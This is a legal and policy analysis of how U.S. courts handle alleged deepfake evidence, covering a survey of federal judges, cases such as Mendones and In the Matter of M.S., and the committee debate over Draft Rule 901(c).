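Judges without experience of deepfake challenges narrowly favoured amending the authentication rules to deal with them, by 487 to 402. Only five of the 15 judges with experience did. The second group is so small that the difference could be due to chance. If experience made no difference and each of the 15 had a 55 percent chance of favouring a change, five or fewer would do so about 8 percent of the time. Esquire Deposition Solutions reads the result as a sign of caution, and it may also mean that judges who have dealt with the problem find the present rules adequate.

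The question also did not specify an amendment. Judges could answer yes whether they wanted to make baseless challenges harder or to keep more doubtful recordings away from juries. The 55 percent figure therefore shows support for doing something about deepfakes, but not how many judges would vote for Draft Rule 901(c).

### The cases behind the answers

The center asked the 15 judges to identify their cases. Four gave enough detail for the researchers to look for the files on PACER, the federal courts' online records system.

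One was a dispute between a law firm and Jason Cyrulnik, a partner it removed in February 2021. In *Freedman Normand Friedland LLP v. Cyrulnik*, Judge Koeltl (2024) ruled on witnesses who would value what Cyrulnik said the firm owed him. His claim included a share of the cryptocurrency tokens that Ava Labs, a technology startup and client, had agreed to pay for legal work.

The disputed recordings were hidden-camera videos of Kyle Roche, a founder of the firm, which a website called Crypto Leaks published in August 2022. According to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site whose article is openly hostile to Roche, he boasts in them that the firm used lawsuits to harass Ava Labs' competitors and obtain inside information. Roche offered a report by an expert, David Kalat, who examined compressed copies from the website. Kalat found cuts in the video and places where someone had obscured other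 speakers' voices, and he concluded that the recordings had been manipulated. He found no sign of deepfake technology but said he could not rule it out.

That last statement is worth very little, because an analyst could say the same of almost any compressed clip. The firm still used it, citing an expert report in a separate California case to argue that the clips might be deepfakes, according to *Kyle Roche Hidden Video May Be Deepfaked, Expert Says* (Berg, 2023).

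In April 2023 the New York court rejected Kalat's report because Roche had submitted it months after the deadline. Roche said he had not thought of hiring an expert until a friend suggested it that February. The court was unpersuaded because the videos had already damaged him and the firm so badly that they had every reason to investigate sooner. According to CoinGeek, the firm's first response to the videos stressed Roche's intoxication and did not suggest that the conversations never happened.

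The court never had to decide whether the videos were genuine, but it had already allowed Cyrulnik's lawyers to question a person who took part in the filmed conversations, a source of evidence outside the files. The two sides settled in June 2024, shortly before trial, according to Law360's *Roche Freedman LLP v. Jason Cyrulnik*.

The second case, *United States v. Sheffler*, was the prosecution of an Illinois prison officer over the May 2018 beating of an inmate, Larry Earvin, which led to his death. The Seventh Circuit (2025) describes the events in its opinion upholding the convictions. At trial, the lawyers argued over whether one side could compile and show a "zoomed-in" clip of footage that the jury had already seen. The case did not involve deepfakes, and the center's researchers did not think the clip was the kind of manipulation that concerned the committee.

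The other two judges described disputes that the researchers could not have found by searching for rulings on deepfakes. One told them about an informant whose false recordings had led to the indictment of an innocent person. This emerged in open court only at the informant's sentencing. The other gave a case number, but the researchers found no dispute about evidence in that file. The judge may have heard about the problem without having to rule on it, or may have settled it orally.

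A docket lists what the parties file and what the court orders in writing. If a lawyer objects and the judge rules orally, the exchange may appear only in a transcript. If the proponent withdraws a suspicious clip, or the parties settle, there may be no ruling. Two more judges, whose cases the researchers could not trace, said that doubts about a recording had never led to a challenge that needed a decision. Capra's earlier searches for reported cases had found none, and the survey helps explain why such searches can miss disputes that judges know about.

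These details also show that the figure of 15 is approximate. At least one judge who answered yes was thinking of an enlarged clip, and at least two had seen doubts that never needed a ruling. The *Sheffler* transcript dates from 2022 and the *Cyrulnik* order from 2023, so if the judges counted those cases, the total for 2024 and 2025 is slightly too high.

### What the count leaves out

The survey counted challenges, whether or not the evidence was fake. It would miss a deepfake that nobody suspected and include a genuine recording that somebody dismissed as fake. The memorandum does not give the outcomes of the 24 to 28 challenges, so they could include many fakes or hardly any.

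Litigants are more likely to challenge some kinds of fake than others. The man accused of the assault outside the bar knows whether he threw the punch, so he has every reason to challenge the clip if it is fake. An insurer looking at a photograph of a dented car, or a shop that receives a picture of spoiled food, doesn't know whether the damage is real, and viewers in the experiment by Tan and colleagues often accepted fakes of this kind. The low number of challenges is therefore better evidence that few litigants are faking videos of their opponents than that few are faking pictures of damaged goods.

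The survey also excluded state courts, which handle most family disputes. Judge Scott Schlegel, of a Louisiana appeals court, told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice in a threatening message, take it to a courthouse and obtain a restraining order against him. A judge may grant an emergency order before the other side can object, and then there would be no challenge to count. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she thinks AI-made evidence is much more common than public reports suggest. She also said she knew of no central place where courts could record it, so nobody can check her impression against figures.

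Forged documents are another gap. Minutes attached to Furman's May report describe a separate Justice Department survey of administrative law judges. These judges hear cases inside government agencies, including claims for disability and veterans' benefits. The survey covers many types of evidence because claimants might use AI, or just a word processor, to forge medical reports. The department hoped to have results in September 2026.

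About 1,140 of the judges whom the center invited did not reply. They may have seen fewer challenges than those who did, if judges who had seen one were more likely to reply, or more, if the busiest trial judges ignored the survey. Even if the judges who did not reply had seen challenges at three times the rate of those who did, only about 70 of the 2,070 invited, or 3.4 percent, would have seen one. Non-response could therefore change the estimate a good deal without changing the conclusion that challenges were rare.

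That conclusion holds only up to January 2026. Capra's April memorandum discusses at least four federal rulings from 2026 in which someone alleged a deepfake. This is not clear evidence of a surge, because the judges who replied to the survey had together been seeing about one challenge a month, and those who did not reply had presumably seen some too.

### Why the same figure supports waiting and acting

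Capra cited the 15 judges in his case for a rule, and a month later the committee's May report cited them as a reason to wait. Law360 Pulse's *Court Rule Changes Uncertain After Few Deepfake Challenges* used the low number to question whether the rules need changing. Nobody disputed the figure. The disagreement is about whether to judge the need for a rule by what courts have already seen or by what they will probably see once it takes effect.

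Undetected fakes weaken the case for waiting less than they might seem to. Draft Rule 901(c) would apply only after an opponent had challenged an item, so a fake that nobody suspected would not trigger it. The number of challenges is therefore the right measure of how often judges would have used the rule, which in 2024 and 2025 was hardly ever.

The case for a new rule depends on growth in the number of challenges, since no rule could take effect before December 2028. The judges who replied were seeing roughly 13 challenges a year. At that rate, a new rule would rarely apply in 2029, but if the number doubled every year from 2025, the same judges would face about 200 challenges in 2029. The survey can't show whether challenges are increasing, because the center has asked the question only once.

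Both sides of the debate can likewise cite the 82 percent who would require an initial showing. Supporters of the draft can point out that most judges already accept its first step, and opponents can reply that these judges evidently do not need a rule telling them to take it.

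## Court cases in which deepfakes were offered or alleged

Court rulings and lawyers' accounts give the outcomes of about a dozen disputes over suspected deepfakes. The survey did not record outcomes. In two disputes, one in California and one in Texas, someone passed off fake recordings as real. In most of the others, a party called a recording fake, offered little or no evidence, and lost. By contrast, New York's highest court excluded three videos even though nobody had shown that they were fake.

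Capra collected most of these cases in his April 2026 memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. He was arguing for a new rule at the time, and his comments on the rulings reflect that.

### False recordings offered as real

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* says the plaintiffs had no lawyer, although Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* describes allegations that lawyers had presented a deepfake. In March 2025 the plaintiffs asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial, and attached exhibits. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that generative AI had created or altered nine of them, according to Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*.

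Three of the exhibits were videos of a supposed witness called Geri Haas. One looked like a real conversation. In the other two, the speaker only slightly resembled the woman in the first. She spoke in a monotone, used odd words, did not pause where a person would, and moved her lips out of time with the speech. EDRM notes that the picture also seemed to loop. The plaintiffs had given Kolakowski an apparently genuine recording of the same person to compare with the fakes, an advantage the volunteers in the laboratory experiments did not have. A photograph from a Ring home security camera showed a man in colour against a black and white background.

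The judge also looked for evidence beyond the images themselves. At a hearing in June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and file sworn explanations. Mendones tried to blame Haas for one video. But the judge pointed out, in a passage quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), that the file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12, while Apple's own AI features require iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro.

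The metadata ruled out one explanation for the strange effects, that the phone's built-in AI had produced them, but it did not prove that the video was fake. Kolakowski said she was assuming the metadata was accurate. That assumption did not disadvantage Mendones, who would have found false metadata even harder to explain.

In September 2025 the judge found that the two videos were deepfakes and permanently dismissed the whole lawsuit. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that she did not have the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate them, and the dismissal meant she did not have to. Capra called the Haas videos some of the worst deepfakes ever and noted that the judge had no way of dealing with anything less obvious.

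*United States v. Hernandez* is the case of the informant whom one judge described in the survey. The Federal Judicial Center's researchers call the recordings in the case "false audiovisual evidence". Prosecutors in western Texas later dropped the case against the innocent person without giving the court a reason. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and had his sentencing hearing in January 2026.

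The forensic examiner Lars Daniel called the evidence a deepfake in a *Forbes* article, which MEXC reposted as *A Confidential Informant’s Deepfake Indicted An Innocent Person*. The researchers did not say that AI was involved. An informant can falsify a recording without AI by staging a conversation, cutting out a few words or lying about who is speaking. The judge who mentioned the case was answering a survey about deepfake challenges, which makes AI more likely but does not prove it was used.

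The prosecutor did not have to authenticate the recordings to obtain the indictment. A federal grand jury hears only the prosecutor's side, and most of the rules of evidence, including the one on authentication, do not apply in grand jury proceedings. Daniel adds that the defense lawyer did not have the file in time to object.

### Videos excluded without proof of tampering

The New York Court of Appeals ruled 4–3 in *In the Matter of M.S.* (Wilson, 2026) that a family court should not have admitted three videos. The videos appeared to show a man sexually abusing his girlfriend's 14-year-old daughter in the family's living room in 2019. Erie County had accused the mother of failing to protect her two children. The videos were the county's only evidence of abuse, so the court dismissed the case against her.

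The FBI had found the videos on the computer of a man in Syracuse, known in the case as B.W., while investigating people suspected of trading child abuse images. He told an agent he had spent years hacking into home security cameras and had saved these clips from one of them. A screenshot on his computer led investigators to the mother's boyfriend. The mother identified him and her daughter in stills from the videos, and the police photographed a living room that matched the one on screen. In an interview, the daughter whispered through tears that nobody had touched her, but the family court did not believe her.

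Under New York law, someone who saw the events or who ran or maintained the camera can authenticate a video. Another witness, expert or not, can do so by testifying that the video accurately shows what was in front of the camera. Chief Judge Wilson, writing for the majority, relied on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 decision about a video of a shop robbery. The court in that case found the foundation inadequate, even though the shop's owner had given the police the tape within two weeks and an officer confirmed that it showed the layout of the shop.

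Wilson thought Erie County had done worse. B.W., who was facing prosecution and never testified, had cut the clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered. About two and a half years had passed before the FBI found the files, 65 times as long as the gap in *Patterson*. The county asked the FBI agent whether he had noticed signs of tampering, and he said no. It never asked whether he had looked for them or been trained to recognise them.

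In the majority's comment on deepfakes, Wilson wrote that if a matching furniture layout was not enough in 1999, it is worth even less now, because forgers usually begin with real footage of a real place and alter only the part they want to change. The furniture would therefore match in a doctored video too. But he insisted that the court was deciding whether the county had done enough to show that the videos were reliable, not whether anybody had altered them.

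Judge Troutman, dissenting, pointed out that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in the family court. The lawyers there had objected to the gap in the chain of custody, and the mother's lawyer had suggested that the videos might be "heavily altered". The theory that B.W. had taken real footage of the family and fabricated only the abuse first appeared on appeal.

Judge Singas, in a second dissent, described what B.W. would have had to do to fake the videos. The videos showed particular objects that police later found in the boyfriend's bedroom, which had a fingerprint lock and no camera. They included conversations in the voices of the boyfriend and the daughter. In one, he asked whether her sore arm was where she "got her shot", and the video was dated shortly after she had received two vaccinations.

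The objects are the hardest fact for the majority to explain. A hacker who watched the living room would have seen the sofa every day, but not normally the contents of a locked bedroom. The vaccination is weaker evidence than it first appears, because B.W. had access to real footage and could have reused a real conversation about it.

Singas also argued that the necessary technology did not exist. According to the research she cited, by 2022 software could convincingly change how people looked in a video of real events, but the best systems for generating whole videos produced pictures of only 128 by 128 pixels. Wilson replied that tools for making deepfakes had been widely available since 2017. Those tools alter existing videos rather than generate whole ones, and footage of two people doing these things in that room would have been hard to find. Singas's argument seems stronger, but it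 depends on the date, and a court could not use it for a video made today.

Evidence from outside the files might have settled the question. Police had taken the boyfriend's computers and cameras, but the county offered nothing from them at trial. A camera might have kept its own records, or overwritten them years earlier. Wilson saw no sign that the county had tried to get a statement from B.W., who had talked to the FBI freely. Nobody can examine the videos again, because the family court ordered their destruction a month after the mother asked for permission to appeal.

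In dissent, Troutman doubted that child protection agencies could find or afford enough video experts. Singas, also dissenting, wrote that if a prosecutor called a defendant's alibi video a deepfake, the defendant might have to pay for an expert or give up his right not to testify. Wilson answered that the ruling did not require child victims to testify and that circumstantial evidence could still help to authenticate a video, but he did not say how much would be enough.

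The decision binds only New York's courts, and it is based as much on *Patterson* as on concern about AI. The clip of the fight outside the bar would probably pass the same test if the bystander testified, but it could fail if she had disappeared and the police had found the clip years later on a stranger's laptop.

A federal appeals court was more willing to accept matching details in another 2026 case, *United States v. Belt*. A relative's security camera had recorded shouting, a fire and a car near a killing on a South Dakota reservation. The footage had gaps, the longest at least 22 minutes, and the car ran over the victim during one of them. An FBI agent had downloaded the footage from the phone of the victim's aunt, who was not available to explain the gaps at trial. The defendants claimed she had deleted parts of it to protect one of the victim's siblings.

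Two of the three appeal judges upheld the murder convictions, as Favro explains in *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes*. They held that the footage met the low threshold for authentication because it matched eyewitness accounts of the vehicle, the fire and the order of events. They also thought the gaps were too random to be the aunt's work. There was no such eyewitness testimony in *M.S.*, which partly explains why the results differ.

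Nobody alleged a deepfake in the Eighth Circuit case *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, but Judge Ralph Erickson raised the subject in July 2026, when he dissented from the full court's refusal to rehear the case. He wrote that advances in AI video were a reason for courts to be stricter about foundation. The prosecution had not told the court what kind of camera recorded the video or how it worked. Those details would have been useful because a motion-activated camera leaves gaps by design.

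### Claims of fakery that failed

Max Amyda, who was tried in Iowa for sexual abuse, argued before and throughout the trial that a video of the crime might be a deepfake, but he had no evidence for this. The state's court of appeals found that circumstantial evidence had authenticated the video, and it dismissed his theory as "bare conjecture". It treated the possibility of a deepfake as a question for the jury, and Amyda had been free to raise it with them. The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction on 9 October 2026, six days before the Boston meeting, according to On Brief, a blog about the state's appeals courts.

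In *DeMissie v. Ford*, the plaintiff sued over a scuffle with security staff at a Las Vegas casino. In a motion about spoliation, the destruction or alteration of evidence, he claimed that somebody had used deepfake technology to insert words he never said into police and casino footage. As evidence, he cited a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video, which he said could not occur naturally.

The police department's systems administrator swore that the department could not add sound or pictures to its recordings. The casino company submitted a forensic analyst's report, which concluded that the company's files were authentic. The plaintiff did not respond to either. The judge watched the footage, saw no sign of alteration and rejected the claim.

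The sworn statements mattered most in that case. Both came from the side accused of tampering, so they would have carried less weight if the plaintiff had produced his own analyst. The judge's viewing added little, because the experiments with viewers give no reason to think that a judge would notice a few words in a well-made voice clone.

In *United States v. Martinez*, in California, the defendant said that some of the government's wiretap recordings were altered or made with AI. He asked to inspect the original recording equipment to prove it. The court refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings at trial under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that its system produced accurate results, and that the defendant could make his argument to the jury.

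Parties seldom use Rule 901(b)(9), at least in disputes that end in a written opinion. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that dealt with authentication under the rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them.

Capra thought the outcome in *Martinez* was less than ideal because it let an unsupported claim of manipulation reach the jury. The outcome could also be unfair to a defendant who was telling the truth, because courts reject claims of fakery for lack of evidence, and the evidence Martinez wanted was in equipment that only the government could examine. The judge had a practical reason to refuse Martinez's request, since any defendant in a wiretap case could make the same one, but an innocent defendant with no other proof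 would also have been refused.

*Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (Berman, 2026) describes *Burnley v. Valentin*, which began as a quarrel between neighbours in Virginia. Burnley had accused his neighbours and the police of harassment, and the parties settled. One agreement barred Burnley from contacting the employers of a neighbour called Walburn. A man who gave his name as Tyrone Jackson then telephoned Walburn's employer and made accusations against Walburn. Walburn said the voice on the recording was Burnley's, but Burnley denied making the call.

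Capra wrote in his summary that the court accepted the recording because a witness knew Burnley's voice. Capra objected that a deepfake can fool this kind of witness, and his objection is supported by the listeners who mistook cloned voices for the real speaker. But the court also had other evidence. The judge played the recording at a hearing on 4 March 2026. Burnley declined the chance to testify under oath that he did not make the call, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Contract* (2026).

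eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic* (2026) quotes a further reason. Burnley had contacted an earlier employer of Walburn's in 2023 and accused him of using and selling illegal drugs, and "Tyrone Jackson" made nearly identical accusations. A forger who knew about the first complaint could have copied it. He could not have made Burnley refuse to deny the call under oath. That refusal was perhaps the strongest evidence in the case, but it would not be available in every court. In a criminal trial, such as one over the fight outside the bar, the prosecutor may not ask the jury to hold the defendant's silence against him.

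Calling a recording fake can also backfire. In *Valenti v. Dfinity*, the defence used video of a lawyer's remarks (apparently the same hidden-camera videos of Kyle Roche as in *Cyrulnik*) to argue that the plaintiff's lawyers should be disqualified. The plaintiff offered an expert's report that the videos were deepfakes. The court sided with the defence and, as Mitchell recounts, took the allegation as a further sign that the lawyers were protecting themselves at their clients' expense.

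Some claims end without anyone testing the recording. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*, a man alleged that prosecutors had used AI-altered police body camera footage to convict him. The federal court found that he had brought some of his claims too late and others in the wrong kind of lawsuit.

### Who had to prove what

California judge Erica Yew has asked whether deepfakes will force people to prove a negative, and who would carry that burden. In these cases, the answer depended largely on the procedure that brought the claim before the judge.

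| Case | Support for the claim of fakery | Who had to prove what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M.S.* | None in the family court | County had to show that the videos were reliable | Videos excluded |
| *Amyda* | None | Prosecution had to meet a low threshold | Video admitted |
| *DeMissie* | A brief jolt in the footage | Challenger had to show that tampering was more likely than not | Claim rejected |
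| *Martinez* | An assertion | Government would have to authenticate at trial | Inspection refused |
| *Burnley* | A denial, but not under oath | Neighbour had to show who was speaking | Recording accepted |

The plaintiff in *DeMissie* carried the heaviest burden of any challenger because he was asking the court to find misconduct. Capra noted that the plaintiff's failure to meet this burden does not mean the footage would have passed every test of authenticity. In *Mendones*, by contrast, the judge raised the issue and then made the plaintiffs explain their own exhibits.

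Outside New York, a bare claim that evidence was fake persuaded nobody, but it had some effect. Burnley's denial was enough to obtain a hearing, and Amyda and Martinez could take their theories to a jury. Higher courts had already discouraged such claims. In *Mooney v. State* (2024), Maryland's top court held that a party offering a video need not rule out every possibility that it is false. In *United States v. Schram* (2025), a federal appeals court said the government did not have to disprove a speculative claim that the children in illegal images were computer-generated. Singas cited both decisions against the majority in *M.S.* The draft federal rule would also have required the mother to present some evidence before the county had to answer her.

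None of these judges appears to have relied on a detection program. Kolakowski could see that the Haas videos were fake, and the Iowa appeals judges saw nothing in Amyda's video that hinted at AI. A visible flaw, such as a mouth that does not match the words, is good evidence of a fake, but the absence of flaws proves little now that good generators rarely leave any. If Anderson's forecast is right, judges will no longer be able to spot fakes by eye as Kolakowski did, though they will still be able to ask a man to deny a phone call under oath.

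### Why the fakes that courts catch are unrepresentative

Courts can describe only the fakes that somebody exposed, and crude fakes are easier to expose. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that litigants offer 20 crude fakes and 80 convincing ones, and that courts catch 90 percent of the crude fakes but only 5 percent of the convincing ones. Courts would then catch 22 fakes, 18 of them crude. A lawyer who read the resulting opinions would conclude that most deepfakes are crude, although four-fifths of them were convincing.

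*Mendones* should therefore not reassure anyone that judges can spot fakes. Capra conceded that the dismissal might deter other litigants, but it will mostly deter people who expect to be caught. *Hernandez* better shows how a successful fake appears to a judge. The record of the earlier prosecution contained no ruling on the recordings, and a judge later learned about them because the informant had already admitted his crime.

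Many suspicious files also never reach a court. Daniel cites McLarens, a British loss adjuster that reported a 300 percent rise in suspected fake documents among its insurance claims in early 2023. Daniel also cites a fabricated video of a medical consultation used to support a disability claim. The McLarens figure counts suspected fakes, and documents rather than recordings, so it is a poor measure of how many deepfakes there are. But it suggests that insurers may see fakes that judges never hear about, because an insurer can pay or refuse a claim without a lawsuit.

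The published record of false deepfake claims has a similar bias in the opposite direction. Amyda's argument is on record because the jury convicted him and he appealed. If the jurors had believed him and acquitted him, the prosecution could not have appealed, and no higher court would have written about the video. Published criminal appeals will therefore tend to show the deepfake defence failing even if it sometimes succeeds at trial.

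## Whether the evidence rules should change

Draft Rule 901(c) would give judges more responsibility for deciding whether a disputed recording is genuine. At present, a judge lets the jury see the clip of the fight outside the bar if a reasonable juror could believe it is genuine. Under the draft, once the defendant had produced some evidence that AI made the clip, the jury could see it only if the judge also found it probably genuine. Capra wanted to publish the draft for public comment in 2026. The Justice Department and at least two other members of the committee thought judges could manage with the existing rules.

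### How the draft would work

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered the latest full version in May 2026. It has two steps:

1. The opponent must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. A bare claim does not oblige the judge to look into the matter.
2. If the opponent does this, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

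The opponent must therefore meet the sufficiency standard first, and the proponent must then meet the preponderance standard. Suppose the man accused of the punch has met the sufficiency standard, and the prosecutor has called the bystander. A judge who thinks the clip is 70 percent likely to be genuine will admit it under both the present rule and the draft. A judge who puts the chance at 40 percent must admit it under the present rule if a reasonable juror could find it genuine, but would exclude it under the draft. If the defendant had produced no evidence, she would admit it under either rule.

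At the second step, a proponent could no longer succeed just by matching one of the examples in Rule 901(b), such as testimony from a witness with knowledge. According to the draft note, that testimony "will not ordinarily prove" that an item is more likely than not authentic, because the witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. The version Furman reported in December 2025 was milder, using "necessarily" instead of "ordinarily".

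This reasoning suits a witness who recognises a voice, as in *Burnley*, but not the bystander. She knows the fight took place because she was there filming it, not because she saw it in the clip. A judge who believes her should find that the clip is probably genuine. The note would be better if it distinguished people who recorded an event from people who only recognise someone in the recording.

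The draft applies only to generative AI, which it defines as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. Capra adapted the definition from a 2023 executive order because he could not find one in a federal statute. One member said in May that he could not tell from reading it what it was meant to cover. The narrow scope is deliberate. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, had warned the committee that the broader term "artificial intelligence" might let parties challenge a genuine security video just because someone had sharpened it with an AI filter. Capra accepted that the narrower term would miss some fakes, but he expected standard tools to catch those more easily.

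As a result, an opponent would have to show both that the item is fake and how someone faked it. In *Cyrulnik*, the expert found cuts and obscured voices in the hidden-camera videos but no sign of deepfake technology. A report like his could show that a recording was seriously misleading without triggering the draft rule. The draft would also not cover an informant who hired an actor to imitate a suspect. Furman asked whether the rule should cover every claim of fakery, which would remove the need for a definition. Capra replied that this would unsettle established law, including the law on authenticating social media posts.

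The draft also requires the challenger to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise. Capra had added this at the Justice Department's suggestion, but Shapiro, the department's representative, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants because judges are reluctant to make defendants reveal their strategy. One member, probably Judge Caproni, imagined a defendant showing the jury a deepfake of a witness who is cooperating with the prosecution, which the government had never seen before. The draft would not prevent that surprise, because it would make the government give notice of its challenge but would not make the defendant hand over the video any earlier.

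### A cloned voice and a restraining order

Judge Scott Schlegel's example, in which his wife clones his voice in a threatening message to obtain an emergency restraining order, shows how much the draft depends on having somebody in the room to object. Schlegel told NBC News that judges "will sign every single time". (Capra reprinted the remark and added a footnote calling it "a little weird" that Schlegel had cast his own wife as the forger.)

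Under a rule like the present Rule 901, she could authenticate the message by testifying that she knows her husband's voice. The judge would hear nothing from the other side and would sign the order. The same thing would happen under the draft. Nobody would be there to challenge the message, so the first step would never begin and the ordinary low standard would apply.

The husband can contest the message at a later hearing. Under the present rule, his denial does not make it inadmissible, because his wife's testimony still satisfies the sufficiency standard. Under the draft rule, he could offer a sworn statement, phone records showing no call from him that day, and evidence that she has no original voicemail. If a reasonable person could find from this evidence that AI made the message, she would have to show that it was probably real, and her recognising his voice would not ordinarily be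 enough.

The draft would help him less here than in a jury trial. Usually one judge decides these applications alone, and a judge who doubts the message can already disregard it. Family courts are also state courts, so the draft would matter only if his state adopted a version of it. He may also have had to leave his house by the second hearing.

The judge at the first hearing could do more by asking questions. A short guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute suggests asking where an item came from, who has had access to it, whether anyone has altered it and what else supports it. The judge could ask the wife to play the message from her phone and show the call log. The judge can do this without an opposing party or a new rule, although a careful forger might have prepared for the questions.

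### What an opponent could show if detection fails

If Anderson's forecast is right, an opponent will not be able to prove fabrication by analysing the file. Shapiro raised this difficulty in May, and Capra suggested looking at the file's history. Furman thought a defendant might meet the first step much more easily, with an affidavit swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra said the judge would still have to find that evidence sufficient, but he did not rule out the approach.

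If judges insist on technical proof, honest opponents will find the first step harder as generators improve, so the rule will help them least against the most convincing fakes. Accepting a sworn denial instead would let almost anyone willing to risk a perjury charge force the proponent to meet the higher standard. Shapiro feared that the government would then routinely have to hire experts. The draft note rejects only a "broad claim" of a deepfake, which leaves judges to choose between these approaches. Many judges in the survey said that something like an affidavit would be enough.

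A judge could reasonably rule that a detection program's flag alone does not support a finding of fabrication, because when fakes are rare, most of the exhibits that even a good detector flags are genuine. The flag would be stronger evidence if the defendant also had a receipt from the other side of town at the time of the alleged events.

The best evidence may be on a device that the challenger doesn't control. The court refused to let Martinez inspect the government's wiretap equipment. Draft Rule 901(c) would not have helped him, because it gives the challenger no right to examine anything. Capra wrote that the rule "is not about discovery", the process by which parties obtain evidence from each other. In a civil case, the challenger could use discovery to ask for the device. A criminal defendant has fewer ways to get it, so a judge applying the draft fairly would sometimes need to order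 access before deciding whether the defendant had shown enough.

If judges did accept sworn denials, the higher standard would be hardest to meet for recordings that nobody can trace. A prosecutor with the bystander and her phone could meet it, but one with only an anonymous upload probably could not, even if the footage was real. The standard would therefore exclude some deepfakes, but also genuine videos whose makers have died or disappeared, or are too frightened to testify.

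### Rival tests

Grossman and Grimm wanted a different test. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Experts Weigh Rule Changes for Deepfake Evidence* describes a version of it that the committee drafted for discussion in May 2024. The last row of the table is a proposal from two professors that the committee rejected in November 2025.

| Approach | What the opponent must show | What the proponent must show |
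|---|---|---|
| Present Rule 901 | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable juror to find the item authentic |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it | It is more likely than not authentic |
| Grossman and Grimm | It is more likely than not fabricated or altered | Its value as proof exceeds its prejudicial effect |
| Two professors' change to Rule 901(b) | No fixed standard | One of the listed examples "may" be enough |

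Grossman and Grimm's test is harder on the opponent than the draft is. If the evidence for and against the bar clip was evenly balanced, the prosecutor would lose under the draft, but under their test the clip would go to the jury under the ordinary rules, because the defendant would not have shown that it was probably fake. The second half of their test, the balancing, is odd because the judge reaches it only after finding that the item is probably fake or altered. A video that is probably entirely fake proves little, so the balancing would seldom get it admitted. The balancing makes more sense for a recording with a small alteration, which may still prove something useful.

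Losey (2024), in *WARNING*, complained that the committee considered deepfakes a "fake problem" and that it thought Grossman and Grimm were wrong. This complaint was too harsh, since the committee was drafting its own rule, though it had no plans to adopt one soon.

The two professors suggested changing Rule 901(b) so that its examples "may", rather than must, be enough to authenticate an item. A judge could then exclude a suspicious clip even if a witness had vouched for it. The committee unanimously rejected this. Furman explained in his report that judges with so much discretion and no standard could reach inconsistent results.

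Delfino wanted judges instead of juries to decide whether evidence is authentic. She argued in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that studies were beginning to show jurors cannot really detect deepfakes. She said the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand", though it later adopted her advice about the term "generative AI".

Nobody has shown that judges are better than jurors at spotting fakes. Capra argues that judges are "repeat players" who will gain experience, but people learn most from experience when they find out whether they were right. A judge who admits a convincing deepfake may never learn of the mistake. Shapiro doubted that having judges decide would help if the fakes were so hard to detect.

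When deciding a preliminary question under Rule 104(a), a judge can consider material that a jury could not, such as a hearsay letter from a phone company. She can also examine the clip before any juror sees it. That matters because people in one experiment leaned towards believing a suspect was guilty after watching a video they knew was a deepfake. The case for giving judges a larger role is therefore stronger if they use it to check where a clip came from than if they use it to try to spot a fake by watching it.

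Even under the draft, a defendant could still argue to the jury that a clip the judge had admitted was fake.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

The law professor Ed Cheng makes the most thorough argument against a new rule, in an essay that Capra's memorandum quotes at length. People trusted recordings, he writes, because good forgeries took skill and time. If anyone can now make one, jurors will trust recordings less, and a video will be only as credible as the witness who presents it. Jurors also overestimate the reliability of eyewitness identifications and their own ability to spot liars, and courts generally deal with those errors through cross-examination, experts and occasional instructions from the judge, without special rules of evidence.

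Capra replied that jurors would be fooled for a long time before they adjusted. He also objected that a general loss of trust would affect genuine and fake videos alike, and he called the essay "nihilistic". His first objection is stronger, because Cheng expects jurors to judge each video by who vouches for it rather than treat all videos the same. But this works only if there is a good witness, so a general loss of trust would still hurt a crime victim whose genuine video came from somebody who has since vanished.

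The member who was probably Caproni had a different objection. Capra suggested that the draft would give the government more protection from a fake defence video than it has now. She replied that the present rules give the prosecution and the defence symmetrical obligations, and that the draft would upset this. The draft applies to both sides, so any imbalance would come from how judges applied it, for example if they enforced the notice requirement only against prosecutors.

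Another member said that forgeries had always been hard to detect and that judges had plenty of practice with them. He saw no need to act just because "some voices" were clamouring for a rule. Furman agreed that courts had handled forgeries well, but he thought deepfakes were different because they were very easy to make, very hard to detect and unusually powerful in front of a jury. Rene Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, wanted to publish the draft before the problem grew.

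He supports this even though the first step would hinder defendants who call the prosecution's videos fake, but the second step would protect defendants who have been framed. In its comments on Rule 707, the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warned that someone could frame an innocent person by altering surveillance footage to place them at a crime scene. It compared this to planting contraband on a suspect.

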